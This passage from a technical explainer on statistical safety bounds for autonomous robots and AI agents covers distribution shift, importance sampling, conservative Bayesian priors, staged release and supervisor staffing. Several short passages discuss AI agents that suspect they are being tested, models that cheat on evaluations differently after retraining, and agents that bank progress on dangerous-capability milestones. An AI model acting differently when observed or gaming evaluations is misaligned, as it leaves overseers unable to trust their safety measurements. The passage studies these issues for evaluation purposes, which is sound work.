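If the company can put an upper limit on the size of a mismatch, it can correct the bound. Let u be the 95% upper bound on the failure rate under supervision. For the example record, with 3 prevented collisions, u is 0.00078. Let f(x) be the chance of a failure in situation x. The corrections below assume that f(x) stays the same in deployment and only the mix of situations changes.

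Suppose a share s of deployment trips falls outside the supervised conditions. The record contains no information about those trips, so all of them could fail. The other trips fail with probability at most u, provided that their mix matches the record. The bound for deployment is therefore

(1 − s)u + s.

For the canceled trips, s is 1%, and the bound is 0.0108, about 14 times u.

A different correction applies if every deployment situation also occurs under supervision, but in different proportions. Let P(x) be the share of deployment trips that involve situation x, and Q(x) its share under supervision. If no situation is more than W times as common in deployment, P(x) is at most W × Q(x), and

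Σ P(x)f(x) ≤ W × Σ Q(x)f(x) ≤ Wu.

Suppose it rained on 10% of the supervised trips and will rain on 30% of deployment trips, with no other differences. Then W is 3 and the bound is 0.0023. The bound allows for the possibility that every collision happens in the rain.

The company may instead know only how much the two mixes differ overall. The total variation distance Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any set of situations. In the worst case, the robot always fails in the situations that are more common in deployment and never fails in the others. The extra probability of those situations is exactly Δ, so the bound is

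u + Δ.

The table applies each correction to u = 0.00078.

| Limit on the mismatch | Corrected bound |
|---|---|
| None needed (identical mix) | 0.00078 |
| s = 0.1% | 0.0018 |
| s = 1% | 0.0108 |
| W = 2 | 0.0016 |
| W = 10 | 0.0078 |
| Δ = 0.001 | 0.0018 |
| Δ = 0.01 | 0.0108 |

An s or Δ of just 8 trips in 10,000 doubles the bound. At 1%, the mismatch accounts for more than 90% of the bound, so collecting more of the same data barely lowers it. Even after a million supervised trips without a failure, the corrected bound would be slightly above 1%.

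In the rain example, Δ is 0.2, so correcting with Δ gives a useless bound of 0.2008, while correcting with the ratio W gives 0.0023. But if even one deployment situation never occurs under supervision, W is infinite, and the company needs to use s or Δ instead.

A small amount of data from the excluded conditions can help far more than another correction. Suppose the company makes 300 supervised trips in those conditions without a collision. If the permitted error is split between the two bounds, the failure rate is at most 0.012 in the excluded conditions and 0.00088 in the original ones. Since the excluded conditions make up 1% of deployment, the combined bound falls from 0.0108 to 0.0010.

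Separate bounds for rainy and dry trips, weighted by their shares in deployment, can also help when the proportions change. If none of the 3 prevented collisions happened on the 1,000 rainy trips, the total is 0.0018, compared with 0.0023 from the simple ratio. If all 3 happened in the rain, the total is 0.0029, which is worse than the simple ratio because the permitted error has to cover two bounds.

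An analyst can treat an AI agent's suspicion that it is being tested as part of the situation. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96% of its test runs but in only 1% of its real tasks. Runs without suspicion then make up 4% of the tests and 99% of deployment, so W is about 25, and a bound of 0.00078 becomes 0.019. The 1% is invented, and the calculation works only if the analyst can tell when the agent is suspicious. An agent doesn't always express its suspicion in words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that allow agents to be monitored are weakening.

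### What an uncorrected shift does to the confidence

Vincent and colleagues study the same problem for robots tested in a simulator. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, adding α to the usual bound preserves its confidence level. This correction resembles u + Δ, but α bounds the change in the failure rate directly, so it also covers changes in the robot's behavior.

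They also derive how much confidence a bound loses without the correction. For example, suppose the delivery robot's collision probability is 1 in 10,000 under supervision and 4 in 10,000 in deployment. A 95% bound from 10,000 supervised trips will be below 4 in 10,000 if there are no collisions, which has a 37% chance. The bound therefore holds for deployment only 63% of the time.

To test the correction, the team again varied the spread of the simulated Ant's starting positions and computed failure bounds with tolerances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. Whenever the change in the failure rate was within the tolerance, the bound held at least as often as guaranteed. Such tolerances suit a robot that fails often, but for the delivery robot, even 5 percentage points would raise the bound from 0.00078 to 0.051.

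Some shifts are harmless. In a test of the Half Cheetah, starting positions that varied less than expected made a bound on its cost hold more often, even though the formula allowed for a loss of confidence. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α can be difficult. To prepare for a shift, they recommend a precise bound with an explicit allowance rather than a generally looser bound.

The allowance also changes limits based on sorted scores. With 10,000 trips, the company can be 95% confident that at most 1 trip in 1,000 exceeds the fifth-largest severity score. If deployment could raise the rate of trips above any given score by 0.5 per 1,000, the company has to use the second-largest score instead. If deployment could raise it by 1 per 1,000, no recorded score is high enough, however many trips the company makes.

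### Situations too rare to appear in the record

If a person is lying on the sidewalk on 1 trip in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 supervised trips has about a 90% chance of never including this situation, since 0.9999^1,000 is 0.905. A million deployment trips would include it about 100 times. If the robot always fails to detect the person, it would cause about 100 collisions of a type the company probably never saw in the trials.

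The zero-failure bound is correct in this case. After 1,000 trips without a collision, it is 3 in 1,000, which allows for 3,000 collisions in a million trips, far more than 100. As long as the supervised trips are representative, the bound covers situations that happened not to occur in them, but it doesn't identify those situations, so the engineers don't know what to fix.

The bound fails if the situation becomes more common. Suppose the company makes 10,000 supervised trips, then deploys the robot near a nightlife district, where people lie on the sidewalk ten times as often and the collision probability is 1 in 1,000. A 95% bound from the supervised trips reaches 1 in 1,000 only if at least five collisions occurred, and on average there would be only one. The bound would be too low more than 99% of the time. Multiplying it by W = 10 would always make it high enough, but the company can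 do this only if it knows that the situation exists and how much more common it is.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling, described earlier for language models' answers, also works for rare situations. The tester chooses the situations, usually in a simulator, and includes dangerous ones more often than they occur in deployment.

The tester draws N situations from a test distribution Q instead of the deployment distribution P. As before, each failure counts as

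w(x) = P(x)/Q(x),

and the estimated failure probability is the average,

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ)ℓ(xᵢ),

where ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On average, each test contributes Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) × f(x). The Qs cancel, leaving Σ P(x)f(x), the failure probability in deployment.

Suppose a cyclist rides out of a hidden driveway on 1 trip in 1,000, and the robot hits the cyclist 10% of the time. If the robot has no other collisions, its collision probability is 1 in 10,000 per trip. In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, the tester would see about one collision. If half the trips deliberately include the cyclist, the tester would see about 500. To correct for the extra cyclists, the tester gives each collision a weight of about 0.002. The weights add up to about 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate.

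In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied this method to aviation software that detects runways in camera images. They tested the software at selected distances and approach angles, then fitted a model to predict where it would fail. They estimated the failure probability by importance sampling on that model, with weights based on how likely each landing approach was in operation. At the time, engineers were using the method to support the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. It needs few runs of the real software, but errors in the fitted model carry over into the estimate.

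An estimate still needs an upper bound, and the Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply to weighted failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one that holds for any number of tests. They draw a share t of the tests from suspected danger zones and the rest from the deployment distribution. No situation is then more than W = 1/(1 − t) times as common in deployment as in the tests, so no weight exceeds W. With confidence 1 − δ,

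p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The middle term shrinks if the tests focus on the right situations. The last term is an allowance for heavily weighted failures that the tests may have missed.

That last term makes the bound weak for rare failures. At 95% confidence, the bound is at least 8.6/N even if no test fails, compared with 3/N for the zero-failure bound. The table shows typical bounds for the cyclist example when half the tests are targeted.

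| Number of tests | Ordinary testing, per 10,000 trips | Importance sampling, per 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 1 million | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 10 million | 1.05 | 1.02 |

A better formula could reduce the last term but not remove it, because testing the cyclist situation thoroughly doesn't rule out other dangers. Only about 5,000 of the 10,000 tests are ordinary trips without the cyclist. Even if none of those fail, the robot could still fail on 3 in 5,000 such trips, or 6 in 10,000. If the company could show that all collisions involve the cyclist, it could run all 10,000 tests on that situation, and a typical result of 1,000 collisions would give a bound of 1.05 per 10,000 trips.

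Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on failures that were much more common. In one example, a car had to brake behind another. The team started with speeds and distances that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 meters per second squared, then simulated it braking at only 3. About 0.8% of cases ended in a collision. The importance-sampling bound approached the true rate faster than the ordinary bound.

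The other example was a drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million tests and 99.9999% confidence, importance sampling gave a bound of 1.38% and ordinary testing gave 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%. The improvement is small, and it comes from tests with thousands of failures.

### When the weights or the test situations are wrong

To set the weights, the company must know how common each situation is in deployment. If cyclists ride out on 1 trip in 100 instead of the assumed 1 in 1,000, the true collision probability is 10 in 10,000, but the method still estimates 1 in 10,000. Running more tests makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the certification company that employs one of the paper's authors, acknowledges that the guarantee depends on a suitable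 operating distribution and a simulator that reflects the real system well enough.

A failure region that the tests never sample contributes nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this point about robot training data, which they select using a model that predicts failures. Reweighting changes how much each selected situation counts but cannot recover situations that were never selected, so their method gives every candidate situation some chance of selection.

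In practice, a tiny chance of testing a situation isn't enough. Suppose a situation that always causes a failure occurs on 1 deployment trip in 10,000 but in only 1 test in a million. There is a 99% chance that none of 10,000 tests will include it, which makes the estimated failure rate too low. If it occurs once, that failure has a weight of 100 and adds 1 percentage point to the estimate, 100 times its true contribution. The mixture in Dietrich and colleagues avoids such extremes by always drawing some tests from the deployment distribution.

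The mixture also protects against a poor guess about where the danger is. In the drone example, the suspected danger zone missed some failures. The bound remained valid because ordinary tests could still find them, but Dietrich and colleagues had to limit the targeted share to 15% to balance the benefit against the errors in the zone. Similarly, the risk scores used by He and colleagues rank situations but are not accurate probabilities. Inaccurate scores make sampling less efficient but don't make the result wrong, as inaccurate values of P would.

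### Predicting what people will do

For a robot that works among people, P has to include how often those people do unexpected things. Researchers usually estimate this with models learned from recordings. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) tested whether these models are accurate enough for rare events.

The models predict a region that a nearby car has only a small probability of leaving. A robot that avoids the region has a guarantee with the same probability of error. Most published work used error probabilities of at least 1 in 1,000. If the probability is 1 in 1,000 for every 10 seconds of driving, the guarantee fails about once every three hours. Cheng and colleagues argue that safety requires an error probability of about 1 in 100 million.

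One study tested models that predict where cars will go, using drone recordings of traffic on German highways. It made the task unrealistically easy by giving every test situation close matches in the training data and telling the models which lane each car would end up in. Even so, models based on the bell curve were reasonable only down to error probabilities of about 1 in 100. Below that, cars left the predicted region far more often than the models predicted, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four bell curves did no better at low probabilities.

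Quantile regression, which assumes no particular distribution, draws the region so that the right share of recorded paths falls outside it. It worked well for common deviations but poorly for rare ones, because hardly any recorded paths lay outside the region. The smallest error probability it could predict accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend holds, accurately predicting a probability of 1 in 100 million would require trillions of kilometers of driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometers in 2018.

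The exact distance is uncertain because the projection extends far beyond the data. But Cheng and colleagues also cite a general result from learning theory that the data required grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error probability. More recent models may predict ordinary driving much better and still be subject to this limit. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are about 0.4 billion kilometers, less than 1/2,000 of one trillion kilometers.

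Cheng and colleagues suggest adding rules about how people interact, for example that a driver who yields to a merging car won't then speed up to hit it. Such a rule can exclude a dangerous event without data on how often it happens. However, the rule works only if people practically never break it, and showing this from observations would take as much data as before. So a simulator can test how the delivery robot reacts when a pedestrian turns suddenly, but the company needs real observations to know how often pedestrians do so.

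### Reusing data after a software update

A software update can change f(x), the robot's chance of failing in a given situation, so the old record applies to the new version only if the company can limit the effect of the change. The simplest case is an update that cannot affect driving, such as a new billing system that runs on a separate computer. The company still has to show that the billing and driving systems are separate.

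Suppose an updated version drives differently from the old one on only a share c of trips. In the worst case, the new version fails on all of those trips, so its failure probability is at most u + c. The company can estimate c by running the new version on sensor recordings from past trips and counting the trips on which its commands differ from the old version's.

If the commands are identical on all 10,000 recorded trips and the permitted error is split equally between the two bounds, c is at most 3.7 in 10,000 and the old version's failure rate is at most 8.8 in 10,000. Their sum is therefore at most 12.5 in 10,000. If the commands differ on 50 trips, that limit rises to about 75 in 10,000. The company would then do better to simulate those 50 trips, as Waymo did with its disengagements, and check whether any end in a collision.

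As with Waymo's replays, the results would be misleading if engineers had used the same recordings to develop the update. In that case, the company should keep counting the 3 collisions until it has new trips, and it still has to show that the update didn't introduce new failures.

Combining trips from several versions doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an old version made 9,000 trips and the current one 1,000, all without a collision. The combined record shows that the average failure probability is at most 3 in 10,000. But all of the risk could come from the current version, which made a tenth of the trips, so its failure probability could be as high as 3 in 1,000, the same bound as from its 1,000 trips alone. The old trips help only if the company can argue that the current version is no worse, or only slightly worse, than the old one.

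That argument is especially hard to make for a retrained neural network, because training can change its response to any input and may also change its behavior under observation. A developer who had measured the effect of the benchmark line on Fable 5.1 and assumed it would be the same for Fable 5.2 would have expected cheating to fall by 4 percentage points, but it fell by 27 in peralice's test.

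## Deciding how much deployment a bound supports

The total risk of deploying a robot depends on how many trips it will make as well as its failure probability per trip, so a bound per trip isn't enough to decide whether to deploy it. If trips are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in m trips is 1 − (1 − p)^m. A failure probability of 0.001 per trip gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 trips and a more than 99% chance in 5,000.

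This chance rises with p, so an upper bound on p also limits it, at the same confidence. For the delivery robot with its supervisors, the bound on p is 3 in 10,000. If the company will accept at most a 5% chance of a collision, that bound supports about 171 more trips. Over another 10,000 trips, the limit is 95%, which is too high to be useful. If future trips depend on one another, the chance still can't exceed m × p.

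A company that can tolerate a few minor collisions would look at their expected number instead, which is at most m times the bound. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) discusses when each measure fits. The chance of any accident matters most to a regulator who wants no harm, or to a manufacturer who fears that one early crash will deter buyers. The number of accidents matters more if each one mainly means paying compensation.

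### Whether the worst trip is still to come

Sorted scores support another statement about the future, without a bound on p. If the n recorded trips and the next m are exchangeable and no two scores tie, each is equally likely to be the worst, as with the language-model prompts earlier. The chance that the worst trip is still to come is therefore

m / (n + m).

The table compares this with the limit on the chance of a collision, for n = 10,000 clean trips.

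| Further trips | Chance that one of them is the worst so far | 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 91% | Nearly 100% |

A new worst trip is not necessarily a failure. If the robot has never come within 60 centimeters of anyone, a trip where it comes within 59 centimeters is the new worst, but it harms nobody.

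A failure after a clean record, however, is always a new worst trip. So before the program starts, the chance that the first n trips will be clean and the next m will contain a failure is at most m/(n + m). This bound does not apply to a company that already has its clean record, so the company cannot conclude that its next 1,000 trips have at most a 9% chance of a collision.

Suppose the company has 11,000 batteries and uses a new one for each trip, in random order. One battery is faulty and will cause a collision, so the trips are exchangeable but not independent. The chance that the faulty battery is among the last 1,000 is 1 in 11, or 9%, which matches the formula. But if the first 10,000 trips had no collisions, the faulty battery must be among the last 1,000, and a collision is certain.

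### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company begins with a small deployment, collects evidence and then expands. The first stage carries little total risk because it contains few trips, and each stage without failures supports a larger one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends staged release for groups of AI agents, from simulations to pilots to full deployment with monitoring. It warns that close human oversight during a pilot can hide coordination problems that emerge when oversight is reduced.

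With the zero-failure bound alone, expansion is very slow. If each stage may have at most a 5% chance of a collision, the delivery company can add 171 trips to its 10,000, then 174, and so on. It would need about 41 collision-free stages to reach 20,000 trips.

Bishop and colleagues speed this up by adding prior confidence, using a result from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. The assessor states only a probability P that the system has no faults that could cause a failure. If it does have faults, its failure probability is some unknown q, and its chance of surviving n trials is x = (1 − q)^n. After n clean trials, the probability that the next kn trials will also be clean is

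(P + (1 − P)x^(k + 1)) / (P + (1 − P)x).

The assessor doesn't know x and so uses the value that makes this probability smallest. The worst case is an intermediate q, because the clean record would nearly rule out a high q, and faults with a tiny q would hardly matter in future. For P = 0.5 and k = 1, the expression becomes (1 + x²)/(1 + x), which is lowest at x = 0.41. An assessor who began with even odds of no faults can therefore give the system at least an 83% chance of surviving the same number of trials again. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that no other prior with the same P gives a lower figure.

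Bishop and colleagues calculate how large P must be for a 95% probability of no failures:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability of no faults (P) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the last row, the clean record adds almost no evidence, and the assessor must already believe the conclusion. In the third row, each stage can be five times as long as everything before it. The risk over many such stages stays below 8% because the assessor started with only an 8% probability that the system had any faults.

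A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. With a constant fleet and a multiple of five, one clean year supports five more years. If the company starts with no vehicles and adds them at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. The safe period h after t years then satisfies (t + h)² = 6t², so h is about 1.45t, and one clean year supports about 17 more months.

In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years without an accident. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, or ten years at the same fleet size. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about 10 months, although this period lengthens again as accident-free operation accumulates. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the period from falling below 15.4 months.

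The weak point is P. A high value may be plausible for a self-driving crane in a factory, where a simple, well-verified emergency brake can prevent every accident of interest, but not for a car that relies on machine learning in city traffic. For such a car, an assessor could claim a very low failure rate instead of none, but the same calculation then works only over periods so short that a failure at that rate is unlikely. Bishop and colleagues also argue for modest prior confidence, citing two systems that came from expensive development programs. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it.

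The argument also fails after one accident, because the accident proves that the system has faults and the assessor has said nothing about how often a faulty system fails. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If the target is less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometers, an accident in the first 100,000 should cause alarm.

Operators also check the data frequently during a staged release. According to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that modify themselves, operators should fix the criteria for a trial release beforehand and should not keep rechecking a confidence interval designed for a single look. The betting method described earlier allows repeated checks.

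### Choosing the least favorable prior

Strigini and Povyakalo's calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, as Salako and Zhao did for possibly dependent tests. The analyst takes the least favorable prior that fits the few beliefs the assessor can support. Zhao and colleagues used the same approach for the road-testing mileages given earlier, but started from a different belief. Their assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to know how likely the failure probability is to be below a less demanding limit b.

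After n clean trips, the least favorable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. A robot at ε is the worst one that still meets the goal, so it is the least likely of the good robots to produce a clean record. A robot just above b is the bad robot most likely to produce one. The confidence that p is at most b is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n).

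Suppose the delivery company and its supervisors aim for 3 collisions in 100,000 trips, and an assessor thinks there is an even chance they have achieved it. The limit b is 3 in 10,000. A robot at the goal has a 74% chance of 10,000 clean trips, and one just above the limit has a 5% chance. Starting from even odds, the assessor's confidence after 10,000 clean trips is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.05), or about 94%. The zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence from the same record, but that confidence describes how often the method errs.

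The number of clean trips required for 95% depends heavily on θ:

| Method | Clean trips required |
|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | 10,000 |
| θ = 10% | 19,000 |
| θ = 50% | 10,900 |
| θ = 80% | 5,800 |
| θ = 90% | 2,800 |

The prior reduces the number of trips needed only if θ is above about 56%. It also can't support a limit below ε, however many trips the robot makes without a failure, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates lower than that.

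A single collision raises the Clopper–Pearson requirement from 10,000 trips to about 15,800. For an assessor who has θ = 90% and thinks that no robot could do better than one collision in a billion trips, the requirement rises from 2,800 trips to about 44,500. The increase is larger because the least favorable good robot is now the one that almost never fails, and a collision is stronger evidence against that robot than against any other good one.

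Many analysts avoid these calculations by choosing a complete prior that seems neutral, such as the flat one, but a flat prior specifies much that nobody has evidence for. With a flat prior and n clean trials, the probability of at least one failure in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). This is easy to confuse with the chance of a new worst trip, which is nearly the same.

Salako and Muhammad measured how much the shape of the prior matters. With a flat prior, 4,602 clean trials give a 99% probability that the next 46 will be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The least favorable prior with those three probabilities required 46,861 clean trials to reach the same 99%, about ten times as many.

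They also describe Littlewood and Wright's earlier result that, after a repair, it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count. In the flat-prior example, restarting requires another 4,602 clean trials, while keeping the failure on record requires 9,229 trials in total. Since the failure must have happened within the first 4,602, at least 4,627 remain.

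When a car moves to a new city, the further driving it needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no more dangerous there. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to show with a 90% prior that it is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 99% sure that the car is no more dangerous in a second city needs another 19 million miles there, while one who is 80% sure needs 170 million.

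That is more than the 69 million miles needed to assess the second city from scratch with the original 90% prior, because the assessor now has only an 80% belief in a comparison and no direct belief about the second city. An assessor who can defend the 90% prior for the second city as well should use it.

The zero-failure bound needs no agreement on a prior, but it doesn't account for evidence such as a well-verified emergency brake. Conservative Bayesian inference does, provided that the assessor can defend the choice of θ. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what share of them proved free of safety faults after long use. An elevator maker may have such a history, but a developer of a new AI agent probably doesn't. It is sensible to report the zero-failure bound first, then the Bayesian result for several values of θ, so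 that readers can see how much the result depends on θ.

The most conservative prior for one prediction can be too optimistic for another, as Strigini and Povyakalo point out. For example, under the seemingly pessimistic assumption that a faulty system fails on every trial, a single clean trial would prove that the system has no faults.

### When the log omits the type of failure

Incomplete records can also undermine a cautious calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and some logs record that it failed but not how. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails on at most about 1 in 10 billion decisions.

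Leaving out the type of failure makes no difference if the log contains no failures, but it can matter enormously after one. In one case, the monitor failed after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who took the type of failure into account needed about 10 trillion more to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignored it. The first assessor believed that neither type could be rarer than 1 in a million billion. If that assessor had assumed a lower limit only on the total failure rate, no number of correct decisions would have been enough.

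Knowing a failure's type can increase the amount of evidence needed afterward. If nearly all of a good monitor's failures are needless interventions, and it almost never misses a danger, then one missed danger is much stronger evidence against the monitor than one failure of unknown type. An analyst who ignores types can't account for this, so the result may be too optimistic even with the least favorable prior.

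If the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every combination the log allows and report the lowest. Recording the types in the first place is better. For each of the 3 prevented collisions, the delivery company should note whether the robot failed to detect the person or detected them and braked too late. The method assumes that reviewers have classified and counted the recorded failures correctly, so the company still needs the earlier correction for missed events.

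### Agents that need several steps to cause harm

Some harms require an AI agent to complete several steps in order. Before release, a developer may test whether an agent could, for example, set up its own computing infrastructure. The harmful event here is the agent completing the whole task. This is rare, so testers divide the task into milestones and run the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. A run is a zero result if the agent doesn't reach the next milestone.

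In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that the meaning of such a record depends on what the agent loses when it fails. They use a published 2024 test in which two early Gemini models each scored zero ten times at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

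If the success probabilities at the four milestones are p₁ to p₄, the chance of 40 failures, ten at each milestone, is the product of the four terms (1 − pᵢ)^10. The analyst rules out any combination of probabilities that makes this chance less than 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when the probabilities are equal. Solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.025 gives p = 8.8%, so the highest chance of passing all four is p⁴, or about 6 in 100,000.

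If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to complete the task. In B attempts, each at a single milestone, such a run can start in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)p⁴. This bound stays at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, any four successes are enough, however many failures come between them. With p = 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same 40 zero results therefore support only 10 attempts.

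The gap widens for larger deployments. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a developer would need about 1,200 zero results if each failure erases the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Wiping an agent's files and accounts after every failure could therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, if the agent can't store its progress somewhere else.

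All these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that at every milestone, whatever happened in earlier attempts, the agent's chance of success in deployment is no higher than it was from the prepared state in the test. The test doesn't check this. An agent that learns from its failures would violate the assumption, as would one that reaches a milestone in a better position than the testers prepared. The calculation also fails if the agent can skip a milestone or find another route.

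It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose 10% of users give the agent a password that makes every step succeed, and without it every step fails. Each milestone then has a 10% success rate when tested with a new user each time. For a task with two milestones, multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of completing the task with one attempt at each milestone, but the true chance is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite earlier research in which estimates from milestones understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

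### What a report on a bound should state

Someone who reads only "95% confidence, fewer than 8 collisions in 10,000 trips" can't tell what the company counted or which deployment the figure covers. The table shows a fuller statement for the delivery robot without its supervisors.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Trial | One delivery trip |
| Event | A collision, or an intervention that reviewers judged to have prevented one |
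| Exposure | 10,000 supervised trips over 100 site-days, all with one software version; 3 events |
| Stopping rule | 10,000 trips, fixed in advance |
| Bound | 7.8 events in 10,000 trips |
| Confidence | 95%, one-sided, with no prior |
| Assumptions | Trips are independent, including those on the same site-day; deployment has the same mix of situations; the log is complete; the other 9 interventions prevented no collisions |
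| Deployment covered | About 66 unsupervised trips, for at most a 5% chance of a collision |

The last row is calculated from the bound in the same way as the 171 trips for the supervised robot. For 1,000 unsupervised trips, the report would have to state a limit of 54%. A company that wants to claim more has to collect more trips, justify a prior or accept a higher risk, and the report should make clear which it has done.

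## Estimating how many remote supervisors a fleet needs

The delivery company's record supports only about 66 trips without supervisors. To make more trips, it could move the supervisors to a control room and have each one cover several robots. The number of supervisors it needs then depends on how often the robots need help. An analyst can estimate that rate from a traffic model, without a sample of failures. In this calculation, the order statistics are the positions of vehicles on a road, not the sorted scores of past trips.

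*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) estimates how many remote supervisors self-driving cars need when merging onto a highway. The highway is a one-lane ring road with ramps, shared by self-driving cars and human drivers. A merging car drives itself unless it might collide with a car on the ring, in which case a remote supervisor takes over.

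A human takes control if both the merging car and a car on the ring could reach the merge point within t seconds. This rule is very cautious because it uses the greatest distance each car could travel in that time, which is vt + ½at² for a car with speed v and maximum acceleration a. Hickert and colleagues set t at 5 to 8 seconds, the time people needed to take over a car safely in one earlier study.

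For example, a car traveling at 30 meters per second that can accelerate at 1 meter per second squared could cover 162.5 meters in 5 seconds. On a one-mile ring, that is about a tenth of the circumference. If the car is equally likely to be anywhere on the ring, the probability that the merge point is within its reach equals this share, d. Hickert and colleagues estimate that d is between 0.08 and 0.11 on interstates in Washington and California.

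### How cooperating cars reduce the need for help

Now suppose S self-driving cars on the ring cooperate with merging cars. The one closest to the merge point slows down or stops to leave a gap, which holds back the cars behind it. A human-driven car triggers supervision only if it is within reach of the merge point and no cooperating car is between it and the merge point.

Let A be the distance from the merge point back to the nearest cooperating car, as a share of the ring. If the S cars are placed independently and uniformly, A is the smallest of S uniform values. It exceeds a only if all S cars are farther away than a, so

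P(A > a) = (1 − a)^S.

This is the Beta(1, S) distribution, which also described the share of trips above the largest of S recorded scores.

A human-driven car at distance h therefore has no cooperating car ahead of it with probability (1 − h)^S. Its own position is uniform too, so the chance that it triggers supervision is the integral of (1 − h)^S from 0 to d, which is

(1 − (1 − d)^(S + 1)) / (S + 1).

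For d = 0.1 and S = 5, this is 0.078, compared with 0.1 without cooperation.

That figure is for one human-driven car. The paper's theorem states it as a bound for the whole ring, but the proof covers only a single car. The paper's numerical example correctly adds up the terms for all the cars. The sum is 0.86 with 11 human-driven cars and 5 cooperating ones. Without cooperation it is 1.1, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

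The sum is too high because it counts a merge more than once when several cars are within reach. A merge needs a supervisor if at least one of the 16 cars is within reach and the nearest is human-driven. If all 16 positions are independent, the exact probability of this is, by symmetry, (11/16) × (1 − 0.9^16), or 0.56. If the 5 self-driving cars share their planned paths but don't make room, the probability is about 0.69.

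### The share of requests that find nobody free

The next step is to work out how often a request arrives when every supervisor is busy. Hickert and colleagues use the Erlang loss formula, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges. Let λ be the number of requests per hour and μ the number that one supervisor can complete per hour. Their ratio, a = λ/μ, is the average number of supervisors who would be busy if there were always enough of them. With k supervisors, the share of requests that find nobody free is

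B = (a^k / k!) / Σ (a^j / j!), for j from 0 to k.

The formula applies if requests arrive independently at a constant average rate and cannot wait, as with a car about to merge. (The paper also requires λ to be less than μ, but the formula works without that condition.)

Suppose the delivery company's robots send 60 requests per hour and each request takes a supervisor 2 minutes on average. One supervisor can complete 30 per hour, so a is 2.

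| Supervisors | Requests that find nobody free |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1.2% |
| 7 | 0.34% |
| 8 | 0.09% |

Two supervisors have just enough hours for the work, but they miss 40% of the requests because requests bunch up by chance. Large teams cope with this better. If the company operated in ten such cities, separate teams would need 70 people in total to keep missed requests below 1%, while a single team serving all ten would need 30.

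### A simulation of California traffic

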